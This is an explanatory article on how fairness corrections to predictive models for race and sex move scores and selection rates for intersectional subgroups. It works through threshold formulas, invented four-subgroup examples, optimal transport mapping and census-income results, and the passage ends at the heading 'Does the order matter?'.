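# How Group Fairness Corrections Change Predictions for Intersectional Subgroups

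## Scores, groups and what a correction changes

A fairness correction is a change to a predictive model meant to treat groups, such as women and men, more equally on some measure. Banks, employers, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to rank people or choose among them. A model that learns from past records often gives one group lower scores than another, or makes more mistakes about that group. But everyone belongs to several groups at once. A woman, for example, also has an age and a race. A correction for one characteristic therefore changes predictions for people who differ on the others.

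In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) trained a model on US Census data to predict income, then corrected its predictions for race alone. The correction raised predicted incomes for minority women but lowered them for majority women, a "net deficit", although women in the data already earned less than men. The drop follows from the arithmetic of the correction, which takes only a few terms to explain.

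### The basic terms

A score is the number a model gives a person, which may be a predicted income, a predicted probability of repaying a loan, or an index of risk. Many institutions then set a threshold and select the people who score above it. The selection rate is the share of people selected, so if 300 of 1,000 applicants clear the threshold, the rate is 30%. Selection can be good for a person (a loan, a job) or bad (a fraud investigation), and a higher rate is a gain only when selection is good.

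A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or nationality, for which unequal treatment is a concern. A group is everyone who shares one value of a sensitive attribute, such as all women. A subgroup is everyone who shares a combination of values, such as minority women. Two attributes with two values each give four subgroups, and *n* such attributes give 2ⁿ. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) counts eight subgroups for a lender that considers gender, race and nationality. Ten such attributes would give 1,024 subgroups, many with very few people.

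### Where the concern with combined attributes comes from

US courts faced the problem of subgroups decades before machine learning researchers did. Five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system that protected longer-serving workers in a layoff. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman who joined after 1970 lost her job in a later recession. The women argued that the system perpetuated the earlier discrimination.

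In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), the federal judge, Wangelin, would not let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of Black women as such. They could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed because General Motors had hired women before 1964, even though those women were white. The judge dismissed the race claim without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could bring it again, and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. The appeals court affirmed the ruling in part in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

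The case is the first example in Crenshaw (1989), *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". Crenshaw criticizes a "single-axis framework" in which courts understood race discrimination through the experience of Black men and sex discrimination through that of white women, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of one of those groups. She notes an exception, the 1980 appeal decision *Jefferies*, which held that the same employment law did protect Black women.

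In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), another of the article's cases, the court restricted the plaintiff to figures on Black women alone. Promoting two more Black women would have brought their number among supervisors up to the expected level, and the court refused to find discrimination from so small a shortfall. Anyone who tests a model on small subgroups faces the same problem.

Computer scientists have mostly applied intersectionality by dividing data into finer subgroups and equalizing some statistic across all of them. Kong objects that this approach accounts for combinations of attributes but leaves out how racism and sexism combine, which the idea was meant to capture. The objection concerns whether equal statistics amount to fairness. A calculation can answer the narrower question of whose statistics a correction changes.

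### Two criteria and their conflict

Write A for a person's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would in fact repay the loan, say) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if the lender selects the person). Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

There is a stronger version for scores. If R is the score, then

P(R ≤ t | A = 0) = P(R ≤ t | A = 1) for every value t

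so the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, and any common threshold will give equal selection rates. Hu and colleagues use this version. To measure departures from it, they compare a group's scores with those of the whole population rank by rank (median with median, top tenth with top tenth), average the gaps, and take the figure for the worst-placed group.

Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It compares only people with the same true outcome:

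P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1 this is the true positive rate, the share of good payers whom the lender selects. With y = 0 it is the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender selects. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires only the true positive rates to be equal.

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when data on one group are scarce. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds avoids both problems, but it requires a reliable record of true outcomes, which is often unavailable. That is a large part of why demographic parity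 is still used. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) note in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for assessing discrimination relies on a test equivalent to demographic parity.

When base rates (the share of each group with Y = 1) differ, a useful model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. Such a model selects good payers more often than defaulters, and equalized odds requires each of these two selection rates to be the same across groups. The group with the larger share of good payers therefore has a higher overall selection rate, but demographic parity requires the overall rates to be equal.

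The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, q its selection rate, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates that the groups share. Then q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR in each group, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR)

The left side is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model is no better than chance (TPR = FPR).

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank. It has 6,000 older mortgage applicants, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 younger ones, of whom 200 would. The base rates are 33% and 10%. Here are three classifiers the bank might use, with the older group's figure first:

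| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

Classifier A satisfies both criteria and is worthless, since it picks 30% of good payers and 30% of defaulters alike. B satisfies equalized odds and fails demographic parity. C does the reverse. A bank that replaced B with C would select 800 fewer older applicants and 80 fewer younger ones. The gap between the age groups would close, and the younger group's selection rate would fall from 34% to 30%. (All 880 are people who would not have repaid on time, so the bank might well be pleased.)

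A related conflict arises for scores that people read as probabilities. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. *Inherent Trade-Offs* proves that, however a score is computed, it can satisfy both calibration and the score-level counterpart of equalized odds only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

 

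*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which proves that theorem, also shows that a score can almost meet the conditions only when prediction is almost perfect or the groups' base rates are almost equal.

### Where a correction acts

Whichever criterion an institution picks, it can intervene at three points.

A correction can change the training data. Reweighing, a common method, gives each record a weight so that group and outcome become statistically unrelated. In the bank's data, 2,200 of 8,000 applicants repay, or 27.5%. If age made no difference, 550 of the 2,000 younger applicants would repay, but only 200 do, so each of those 200 records gets a weight of 550/200 = 2.75. The 2,000 older applicants who repay each get a weight of 1,650/2,000 = 0.825. Weights for applicants who default are calculated the same way. Both age groups then have a repayment rate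 of 27.5% in the weighted data, and a model trained on that data will tend to rely less on age.

It can change the training objective. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A corrected version minimizes

error + λ × (gap between the groups)

where the gap might be the difference in average scores and λ is a number that the developer sets. At λ = 0 nothing changes. As λ grows, training gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

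The institution can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate threshold for each group, say 0.60 for one and 0.52 for the other. Equalized odds sometimes also requires deciding at random for some people whose scores fall between two cut-offs. The method needs only the score and the person's group, so it is easy to add to a finished system, but the institution must know the group when it makes the decision.

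### Measuring what changed

All of these criteria describe the state of things after a correction. To see who gained and who lost, one has to compare each person's score before and after. The shift for person *i* is the corrected score minus the original one:

dᵢ = s′ᵢ − sᵢ

A predicted income that goes from $40,000 to $38,500 has a shift of −$1,500. For a subgroup *g* with n people, the average shift is

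D(g) = (1/n) × (sum of dᵢ over everyone in g)

An average over a whole group can hide opposite changes in its subgroups. If a correction lowers the scores of 900 majority women by 0.01 each and raises the scores of 100 minority women by 0.09 each, the average change for women is zero.

Measuring the average change within each subgroup helps, but that average can still hide changes to individual decisions. Take a subgroup of 100 people, 30 of whom score above a threshold of 0.50. After a correction, eight people who had scored 0.48 score 0.52, eight who had scored 0.52 score 0.48, and all other scores stay the same. The average shift is (8 × 0.04 − 8 × 0.04)/100 = 0, and the selection rate is 30% before and after. Yet 16 people have a different decision, and eight of them have lost a loan or a job that they would have received under the original model. The average can also change when no decision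 does, for example if all 100 scores fall by 0.03 but none started within 0.03 above the threshold.

A subgroup's record needs at least two counts besides the average: how many people moved up across the threshold and how many moved down. These counts also help identify the kind of correction. Lowering a fixed threshold for a subgroup can only add people, and raising it can only remove them. If eight people moved up and eight moved down, the correction either changed the order of people within the subgroup or made some decisions at random.

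## Why group thresholds move subgroups in opposite directions

A lender that only wants to minimize mistakes needs just one threshold for all applicants, but if it must also approve equal shares of majority and minority applicants, it usually needs a separate threshold for each race. Because each race's threshold applies to both men and women, switching from one threshold to two is enough to raise approvals for minority women and lower them for majority women.

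### One threshold per group

Suppose that a score s is the true probability that an applicant will repay, and that a wrong approval costs the lender as much as a wrong refusal. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and refusing is a mistake with probability s, so approval is the better choice whenever s is above 0.50, whoever the applicant is. If the two mistakes have different costs, the threshold changes but is still the same for everyone. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that a single threshold is also best for courts deciding whom to detain before trial. The court's threshold depends on how it weighs the harm of detention against the violent crime that detention prevents.

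Demographic parity changes the problem, because the lender must now approve the same share of each group. Say it refuses an applicant with a score of 0.70 and approves another from the same group with a score of 0.60. It should expect 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 mistakes on the pair. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's approval rate as it was and brings the expected mistakes down to 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90. The lender can go on making such swaps until, in each group, everyone it approves scores higher than everyone it refuses. That is a threshold rule, and if one group tends to score higher than the other, equal approval rates require different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a court that detains white defendants with risk scores above 4 but Black defendants only with scores above 6. (Selection is a harm in this case, so the higher threshold is the one to hope for.)

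It remains to find how far each threshold moves. Let p₁ and p₀ be the two groups' shares of the population, and let group 1 be the one with the higher approval rate at 0.50. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, show that the thresholds with the fewest errors are

τ₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁)

τ₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

where t is a single number, just large enough to bring the two approval rates together.

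A short argument leads to the same place. Imagine that the lender has already reached parity and then lowers both groups' approval rates by the same tiny fraction ε. Parity still holds. The applicants who lose out are those right at the thresholds, and refusing an applicant with score τ instead of approving changes the expected number of mistakes by τ − (1 − τ) = 2τ − 1. Out of N applicants, the cut affects εNp₁ in group 1 and εNp₀ in group 0. If it reduced the total number of mistakes, the lender should make it, and if it added to them, the lender should raise both rates instead. At the best pair of thresholds the effect must therefore be zero:

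p₁(2τ₁ − 1) + p₀(2τ₀ − 1) = 0

Since p₁ and p₀ add up to 1, this simplifies to p₁τ₁ + p₀τ₀ = 1/2. The average threshold that applicants face stays at 0.50, so one group's threshold goes down only if the other's goes up.

The smaller group's threshold also moves further. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of applicants, the smaller group's threshold falls by 0.08 when the larger group's rises by 0.02. Moving a threshold by a given amount causes fewer mistakes in a smaller group, so closing the gap with the fewest mistakes means moving that group's threshold more. A lender that accepts a remaining gap of, say, five percentage points can use the same formula with a smaller t. This partial correction moves each threshold in the same direction as a full one, but less far.

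### Adding a race term and a sex term

The formula covers groups that do not overlap. Race and sex do overlap, since every applicant belongs to a race group and a sex group. One way out is to split the population into all its subgroups and look for a separate threshold in each, but k overlapping groups can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, prove that the lender does not need so many numbers. If the aim is parity for each of the k groups, the rule with the fewest errors depends on only k numbers, one for each group, and a person's threshold follows from the groups that the person belongs to:

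threshold for person x = 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ λ_g (g(x) − w_g)

Here the sum runs over all k groups, g(x) is 1 if the person is in group g and 0 if not, w_g is the group's share of the population, and λ_g is the number attached to the group. (The paper prints 1 in place of w_g, but its constraint gives w_g. The terms are added together in either case.) With ten attributes of two values each, the lender needs 20 values of λ_g instead of 1,024 thresholds.

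To find the λ values, an algorithm starts with each at zero and computes every group's selection rate. It raises λ for groups selected too often, lowers it for groups selected too rarely, and repeats. This step needs only scores and group memberships, not repayment records. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) derive the same structure differently in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. They show that when the lender requires parity separately for each attribute, the best adjustment to the threshold is a sum with one term per attribute.

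For race and sex, the terms for the two race groups combine into a single race term r, and those for men and women into a sex term s. The threshold becomes

0.50 + r + s

Comparing a score with 0.50 + r + s is the same as subtracting r and s from the score and comparing the result with 0.50. So a person's shift is −r − s, a part for race plus a part for sex. Suppose majority applicants and men have the higher approval rates before any correction. Then both parts are negative for majority men and positive for minority women. For majority women the race part is negative and the sex part is positive, and for minority men the race part is positive and the sex part is negative. In these two subgroups, the shift has the same sign as the part with the larger absolute value.

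The sum is exact for demographic parity. Equal false positive rates lead to a slightly different formula, in which Globus-Harris and colleagues add the group terms first and then put the total z into a ratio:

threshold = (1 + z)/(2 + z)

A total of 0.2 gives a threshold of about 0.545, and a total of −0.2 gives about 0.444, so totals of equal size and opposite sign no longer move the threshold by equal amounts. But the threshold still rises with z as long as 2 + z is positive, and a race term and a sex term of opposite sign still move it in opposite directions.

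### An illustrative example with four subgroups

This example uses four subgroups of equal size with invented scores. Each subgroup's scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.50 centered on its mean, so moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the decision for 2% of the subgroup. The table gives each subgroup's selection rate at a common threshold of 0.50 and under three corrections.

| Subgroup | Mean score | No correction | Race only | Sex only | Both |
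|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 0.63 | 76% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Majority women | 0.47 | 44% | 34% | 60% | 50% |
| Minority men | 0.53 | 56% | 66% | 40% | 50% |
| Minority women | 0.37 | 24% | 34% | 40% | 50% |

Without a correction, the lender approves 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants. The race correction sets the threshold at 0.55 for majority applicants and 0.45 for minority applicants, which brings both approval rates to 50%. The rate for majority women falls by 10 points and the rate for minority men rises by 10, although minority men already had the higher rate. If each subgroup has 1,000 people, 100 majority women no longer get loans they would have received under the original model, and 100 more minority men get loans.

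Majority women face the higher threshold because the lender sets it at 0.55 for the majority as a whole, and men's high scores raise the majority's average. The women's mean, 0.47, is below the average for all applicants, but a correction for race alone does not adjust for that. It also leaves the gap between men and women unchanged at 32 points (66% against 34%).

Hu and colleagues found a "net deficit" for majority women, which is a change in the same direction. Their correction, however, uses optimal transport to move whole score distributions instead of setting thresholds.

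Correcting for sex alone has the mirror-image effect. With thresholds of 0.58 for men and 0.42 for women, the rate for minority men drops from 56% to 40%, while the rate for majority women rises from 44% to 60%. The race gap stays at 20 points.

When the lender corrects for both race and sex, the shifts add up. Majority women get −0.05 for race and +0.08 for sex, a total of +0.03, so they gain 6 points. Minority men get the opposite shifts and lose 6 points. Majority men lose 26 points and minority women gain 26, because their two shifts have the same sign. If the lender corrects for race alone, majority women instead lose 10 points and minority men gain 10.

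These results depend on the sex gap being larger than the race gap. If the gap sizes were swapped, so that majority women had a mean of 0.53 and minority men 0.47, majority women would lose 6 points and minority men would gain 6 under the combined correction. Knowing only that women or minorities started with lower scores is therefore not enough to predict whether the subgroups in the middle gain or lose.

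The effects of a correction also depend on group size. If minority applicants are 20% of the population, with the original means and equal numbers of men and women in each race group, the race thresholds are 0.52 for the majority and 0.42 for the minority. A race correction then lowers the selection rate of majority women by only 4 points (44% to 40%) and raises that of minority men by 16 (56% to 72%). If the lender also corrects for sex, the race part of +0.08 for minority men cancels the sex part of −0.08, so their selection rate stays at 56%, while majority women gain 12 points.

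The corrections reduce accuracy only slightly in this example. If the scores are true probabilities, the lender's expected error rate is 35.7% with no correction, 36.2% with the race correction and 37.5% with both corrections. Since only the cut-offs move, no majority woman gains a loan from the race correction and no minority man loses one.

### When race and sex interact

Correcting for both attributes gave all four subgroups the same selection rate because the example set women's mean 0.16 below men's in both the majority and the minority, so one sex term worked for both. A second invented example has the same even spread of scores, but the gap between women's and men's means differs between the majority and the minority.

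| Subgroup | Mean score | No correction | Race only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 0.60 | 70% | 60% |
| Majority women | 0.50 | 50% | 40% |
| Minority men | 0.40 | 30% | 40% |
| Minority women | 0.50 | 50% | 60% |

The overall mean is 0.50. The majority's mean is 0.05 above it and the minority's is 0.05 below, while men and women have the same mean. Adding these effects would give majority women a mean of 0.50 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.55. Their actual mean is 0.50, and the difference of −0.05 is the interaction. The interaction is also −0.05 for minority men, and +0.05 for majority men and minority women.

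The race correction again sets thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45. The lender then approves 50% of the majority, the minority, men, and women, so both gaps are zero. But it approves 60% of majority men and minority women, and only 40% of majority women and minority men.

The correction narrowed the range of approval rates across the four subgroups, which had run from 30% to 70%. But it also created a 20-point gap between majority women and minority women, whom the lender had previously approved at the same rate.

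A sex correction cannot help, because there is no sex gap left to close. No other choice of r and s would equalize the rates either. Equal rates in this example would require thresholds that match the four means, so the men's threshold would have to be 0.10 higher than the women's in the majority and 0.10 lower in the minority. But when the threshold is 0.50 + r + s, the difference between the men's and women's thresholds must be the same in both race groups.

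*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each subgroup, which requires enough data on each one.

### Fairness gerrymandering

An auditor who checked the second example by race and then by sex would find nothing wrong. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. In fairness gerrymandering, a model looks fair for each group taken alone but treats some subgroups very differently. It can be deliberate, but here it was accidental, since the lender only wanted to close the race gap.

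Their own example is more extreme. Half the population is Black and half is white, half of each group are men, and a classifier selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. It selects 50% of each race and each sex, but its selection rate is 100% for two of the four subgroups and 0% for the other two. If the true outcomes have nothing to do with race or sex, this classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute, so switching from demographic parity to a criterion based on true outcomes would not expose the problem.

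*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for finding such subgroups, gives an example with three made-up races and four age bands. A classifier accepts the same proportion of every race and every age band, but rejects everyone who is both in the youngest band and "Blue", one of the races. With more categories, the whole loss can fall on a single subgroup.

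Checking subgroups directly avoids this problem. A group's selection rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by their size, so if every subgroup has a rate of 50%, every group does too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) derives this from the law of total probability, and Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, prove it for a broad class of fairness measures that includes equal opportunity. Equal group rates do not guarantee equal subgroup rates, because different sets of subgroup rates can produce the same group averages.

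Checking every subgroup is difficult because there are so many. Ten attributes with two values each define 20 groups, but including every combination of two or more attributes raises the total to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Matilla and colleagues report up to 5.8 billion groups for US Census data, using the characteristics listed in California's consumer privacy law. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the worst-treated subgroup in every dataset, although common learning methods often do well in practice.

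Kearns and colleagues also multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population and require that the product not exceed a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up a quarter of the population may differ from the overall rate by at most 4 points, while a subgroup of 1% may differ by any amount. They weight by size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that such a test fails to protect minorities. That is hard to deny, and minorities are the people the test is meant to protect. Globus-Harris and colleagues weight their constraints in the same way.

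### Possibility, direction and frequency

A single worked example can prove that an outcome is possible, even if its numbers are artificial. The two examples above show that a race correction can lower approvals for a subgroup that was already below average, and that it can remove both single-attribute gaps while leaving large differences between subgroups.

Before changing any decisions, a lender that has computed its race and sex terms can add them for each subgroup to see whether that subgroup's threshold will rise or fall.

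The number of people affected by a shift depends on how many have scores between the old and new thresholds. In the first example, the 10% of majority women who scored between 0.50 and 0.55 lost their approval.

How often any of this happens depends on the score distributions of real subgroups, so it cannot be determined by calculation alone. Some evidence suggests that the patterns are not rare. Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar hidden gaps on real datasets. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study of government data, compares prediction errors by race and religion. The results by race alone suggested very little bias for African populations, but when the researchers combined race with religion, African people had the highest average error of all. This example shows a hidden gap in errors rather than selection rates, and it does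 not show the effect of a correction.

Real subgroups can differ widely. Morina and colleagues find that 30% of white men and 6% of Black women have high incomes in the Adult dataset, a sample from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers use heavily. To tell whether race and sex interact, we would also need the rates for white women and Black men, because the interaction is a comparison of all four rates.

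Single-attribute gaps also don't reliably predict subgroup gaps. Molina and Loiseau cite earlier experiments across several classifiers and datasets, in which subgroup gaps were sometimes unrelated to single-attribute gaps, sometimes correlated with them and sometimes equal to them. They also show that single-attribute gaps determine subgroup gaps when the attributes are independent of each other, both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. The ratios between selection rates then multiply. If the highest selection rate is 1.5 times the lowest across races and twice the lowest across sexes, it is three times the lowest across subgroups.

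The second example meets the first condition but not the second. Race and sex are independent among all applicants, with a quarter in each subgroup. But among those the lender approves after the race correction, 30% are majority men, 20% majority women, 20% minority men, and 30% minority women. Both single-attribute ratios are 1, so the rule would predict no difference between subgroups, but the true ratio is 60 to 40. Molina and Loiseau consider their conditions too strong to expect in real data.

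## Mapping scores by race and sex in turn: the calculation and a test on US incomes

Separate thresholds for each group are enough when an institution only makes yes-or-no decisions. An insurer uses the score itself to set a premium, so a correction has to give every customer a new score. An optimal transport correction moves each group's scores to a common distribution with the least total change. Hu and colleagues apply it to one attribute at a time, which lets them track a subgroup's scores at each step.

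### From a rank to a new score

The correction finds a person's rank within the group, then looks up the score at that rank in an averaged distribution.

In the first four-subgroup example, a majority woman with a score of 0.50 scores higher than 40% of the majority. The minority score at the same rank is 0.40. Because the two race groups are equally large, she and a minority applicant with a score of 0.40 both get the score halfway between, 0.45. If the minority were only 20% of applicants, both would get 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48, so the minority applicant's score would rise by 0.08 and the majority woman's would fall by 0.02.

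In general, the new score of a person in group *a* with score *s* is

s′ = Σ p_b × Q_b(F_a(s))

F_a(s) is the person's rank, the share of group *a* with a score of *s* or less. Q_b(u) is the score at rank *u* in group *b*, p_b is group *b*'s share of the population, and the sum runs over all groups.

Total change here means the average squared shift in score. To keep it small, the correction must leave people in the same order within their group. Suppose two people in a group score 0.40 and 0.60, and the new scores to assign are 0.45 and 0.65. Keeping their order gives a sum of squared shifts of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, while swapping it gives 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085. So people at the same rank in the two groups should get the same new score, and the weighted average of their original scores gives the smallest weighted sum of squared shifts.

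If the original score is the best possible prediction, the correction raises the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) by exactly the average squared shift in scores.

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) applied the same map from rank to averaged distribution to two groups' data rather than to a finished model's scores. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) credits a 2020 paper with proving that the averaged distribution is best for squared error, and notes that researchers have since extended the approach to other measures of error.

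### Two steps in the additive example

In the same example, each gap is the same size at every rank, so the two steps move scores by the same amounts as the thresholds moved. The race step lowers majority scores and raises minority scores by 0.05, and the sex step lowers men's scores and raises women's scores by 0.08.

| Subgroup | Original mean | After race step | After race and sex steps | Full race, five-eighths sex |
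|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Majority women | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Minority men | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Minority women | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Majority women's scores fall in the race step and then rise in the sex step. The woman who started at 0.50 drops to 0.45 and then rises to 0.53. If the institution stops after the race step, for example because the law lets it use race but not sex or because nobody recorded sex, her score stays at 0.45.

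Mapping scores by sex first and then by race gives the same final scores, but the intermediate scores differ. Majority women rise from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fall to 0.50, while minority men fall from 0.53 to 0.45 and then rise to 0.50.

The race step preserves the order of people within each race group, but the sex step can change it, since it moves majority men and majority women in opposite directions. People in the same subgroup keep their order throughout because they go through the same order-preserving maps.

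### Correcting only part of a gap

A partial correction gives each person a weighted average of the old score and the fully corrected one:

s_ε = (1 − ε) × s′ + ε × s

Here ε is the share of the gap that remains after the correction, so ε = 0 removes the whole gap and ε = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues allow a different ε for each attribute.

The last column of the table uses ε = 0 for race and ε = 3/8 for sex. Majority women lose 0.05 in the race step and gain five-eighths of 0.08, also 0.05, in the sex step, so their average is unchanged. Minority men gain 0.05 and then lose it. The average for majority men falls by 0.10, and the average for minority women rises by 0.10. This removes the race gap and shrinks the gap between men and women from 0.16 to 0.06. The average squared shift is 0.005, compared with 0.0025 for the race step alone and 0.0089 for both steps in full.

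A partial correction can also apply to only part of the score range. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require parity only in the tails of the distribution. They argue that many applications raise fairness concerns only in certain regions of the distribution, and that constraining all of it can reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

### The test on census incomes

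Hu and colleagues used 600,041 records of working adults from US Census data for ten southern states, from California to Florida. Men made up 52.3% of the sample and the racial minority 10.7%. The median income was $17,000 higher for men than for women, and $10,000 lower for the minority than for everyone else. The gap between men and women was smaller within the minority, so race and sex interact in this dataset.

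The researchers trained a standard model of many small decision trees on 64% of the records to predict the logarithm of income. They used another 16% to estimate the ranks and averaged distributions, which needs predictions and group memberships but not true incomes. They tested the result on the remaining 20% and repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

Fully correcting for gender and race raised the mean squared error by 9%, from 0.547 to 0.596. Unfairness, measured as the sum of one gap for race and one for gender, fell by 95%, from 0.378 to 0.019. The correction itself took about nine seconds.

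Individual predictions can change a lot even though error increases by only 9%. If the original model were the best possible predictor, an increase of 0.049 would correspond to a typical shift of about 0.22 in log income, or 20% to 25% of a person's predicted income.

In a second task the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.9% with a correction for gender and to 80.4% with corrections for gender and race. Correcting for both reduced their combined unfairness from 0.354 to 0.009. The comparison method, from a widely used package called Fairlearn, left it at 0.207, but this may not be a fair comparison because Fairlearn seems to have corrected for gender only. It had cut gender unfairness from 0.170 to 0.021, which leaves 0.186 for race, almost the same as the uncorrected model's 0.184. Its accuracy was also the same in the gender-only and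 two-attribute comparisons.

A third task, predicting who had public health insurance, was easier to correct. Unfairness fell from 0.127 to 0.011, while accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.2%.

Hu and colleagues also plotted the average shift in predicted income for two subgroups under each single correction. Minority women's predicted incomes rose under both corrections, and rose more under the race correction than under the gender correction. The researchers remark that majority women might object to correcting for race first, because the race correction lowers their predicted incomes. They give the directions of these shifts in the text, but no dollar amounts.

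Assuming each gap is the same at every rank, the median gaps give a rough estimate of how much each correction changes predicted incomes. A race correction would lower majority incomes by 10.7% of $10,000, about $1,100, and raise minority incomes by the other 89.3%, about $8,900. A gender correction would raise women's incomes by 52.3% of $17,000, also about $8,900. Majority women would lose much less from the race correction than minority women would gain, because the majority is so much larger, and the gender correction would raise majority women's incomes by about eight times that loss. The real gaps vary by rank, and the model predicts log income rather than dollars, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

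### Keeping women's average constant

Hu and colleagues also show how to correct for race "without disadvantaging women". Their setting combines the race correction with a weak gender correction, one-sixth the size. (The paper states this as a value of ε, but since ε is the share of the gap that remains, one-sixth makes sense only as the strength of the correction.)

The average predicted income of all women together stays constant. Minority women gain from both the race correction and the gender correction, so the average for majority women must fall. If the racial mix among women is the same as in the whole sample, every $1,000 that minority women gain on average comes with an average loss of about $120 for majority women.

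The difference is clearer in the additive example. After the race step alone, women still average 0.42, so keeping their average constant requires no sex correction. Keeping the average for majority women constant requires five-eighths of the full sex correction.

The race correction lowered women's average in the census data, since otherwise there would have been nothing to offset. The rough estimate above cannot explain this fall, because it assumes equal gaps at every rank and the same racial mix among men and women, in which case women's losses and gains cancel. The fall must come from gaps that differ by rank, a racial mix that differs between men and women, or the conversion between log income and dollars. An institution that wants to protect majority women would have to set the gender correction by majority women's average and check it on its own data.

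### EquiPy

The same group of researchers turned the method into free software, which Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), in *EquiPy*, describe. The package works with the output of any model. A user supplies predictions and sensitive attributes, chooses an order and, if desired, a value of ε for each attribute. EquiPy then draws three kinds of chart:

- the distribution of scores in each group, before and after each step;
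- error against unfairness, with an arrow for each step and a separate path for every possible order;
- the amount of unfairness that each step removes.

It also stores everyone's predictions after each step, so users can calculate the average shift of any subgroup or count the people who cross a threshold. None of the built-in charts shows these results. The unfairness figure is again a sum over single attributes.

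The case study in the package's documentation again predicts log income from census data. Here is unfairness at each stage, with ethnicity first:

| Stage | Ethnicity | Sex | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.783 |
| After ethnicity step | 0.047 | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| After sex step | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.106 |

The ethnicity step raised the mean squared error only from 0.544 to 0.552. It barely changed the gap between men and women, much as the race correction in the additive example left the sex gap unchanged.

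In the ethnicity column, however, unfairness goes back up in the sex step, from 0.047 to 0.073, so the share of the original gap that the correction removes drops from 89% to 83%. Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe this as almost no increase compared with the initial value, which is a reasonable description of its relative size. But if each step preserved the other's correction, there should be no increase beyond estimation error.

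A year earlier, Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2024) presented a similar pattern in US cancer records in *Fairness and Discrimination with Multiple Attributes*. Their model predicted one-year mortality for 547,878 people with melanoma. Correcting for ethnic origin reduced unfairness by origin from 0.237 to 0.035, but then correcting for gender raised it to 0.047. In their slides, they state that the gender correction reduces fairness regarding origin, and suggest correcting for gender only halfway if origin has priority.

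### Does the order matter?

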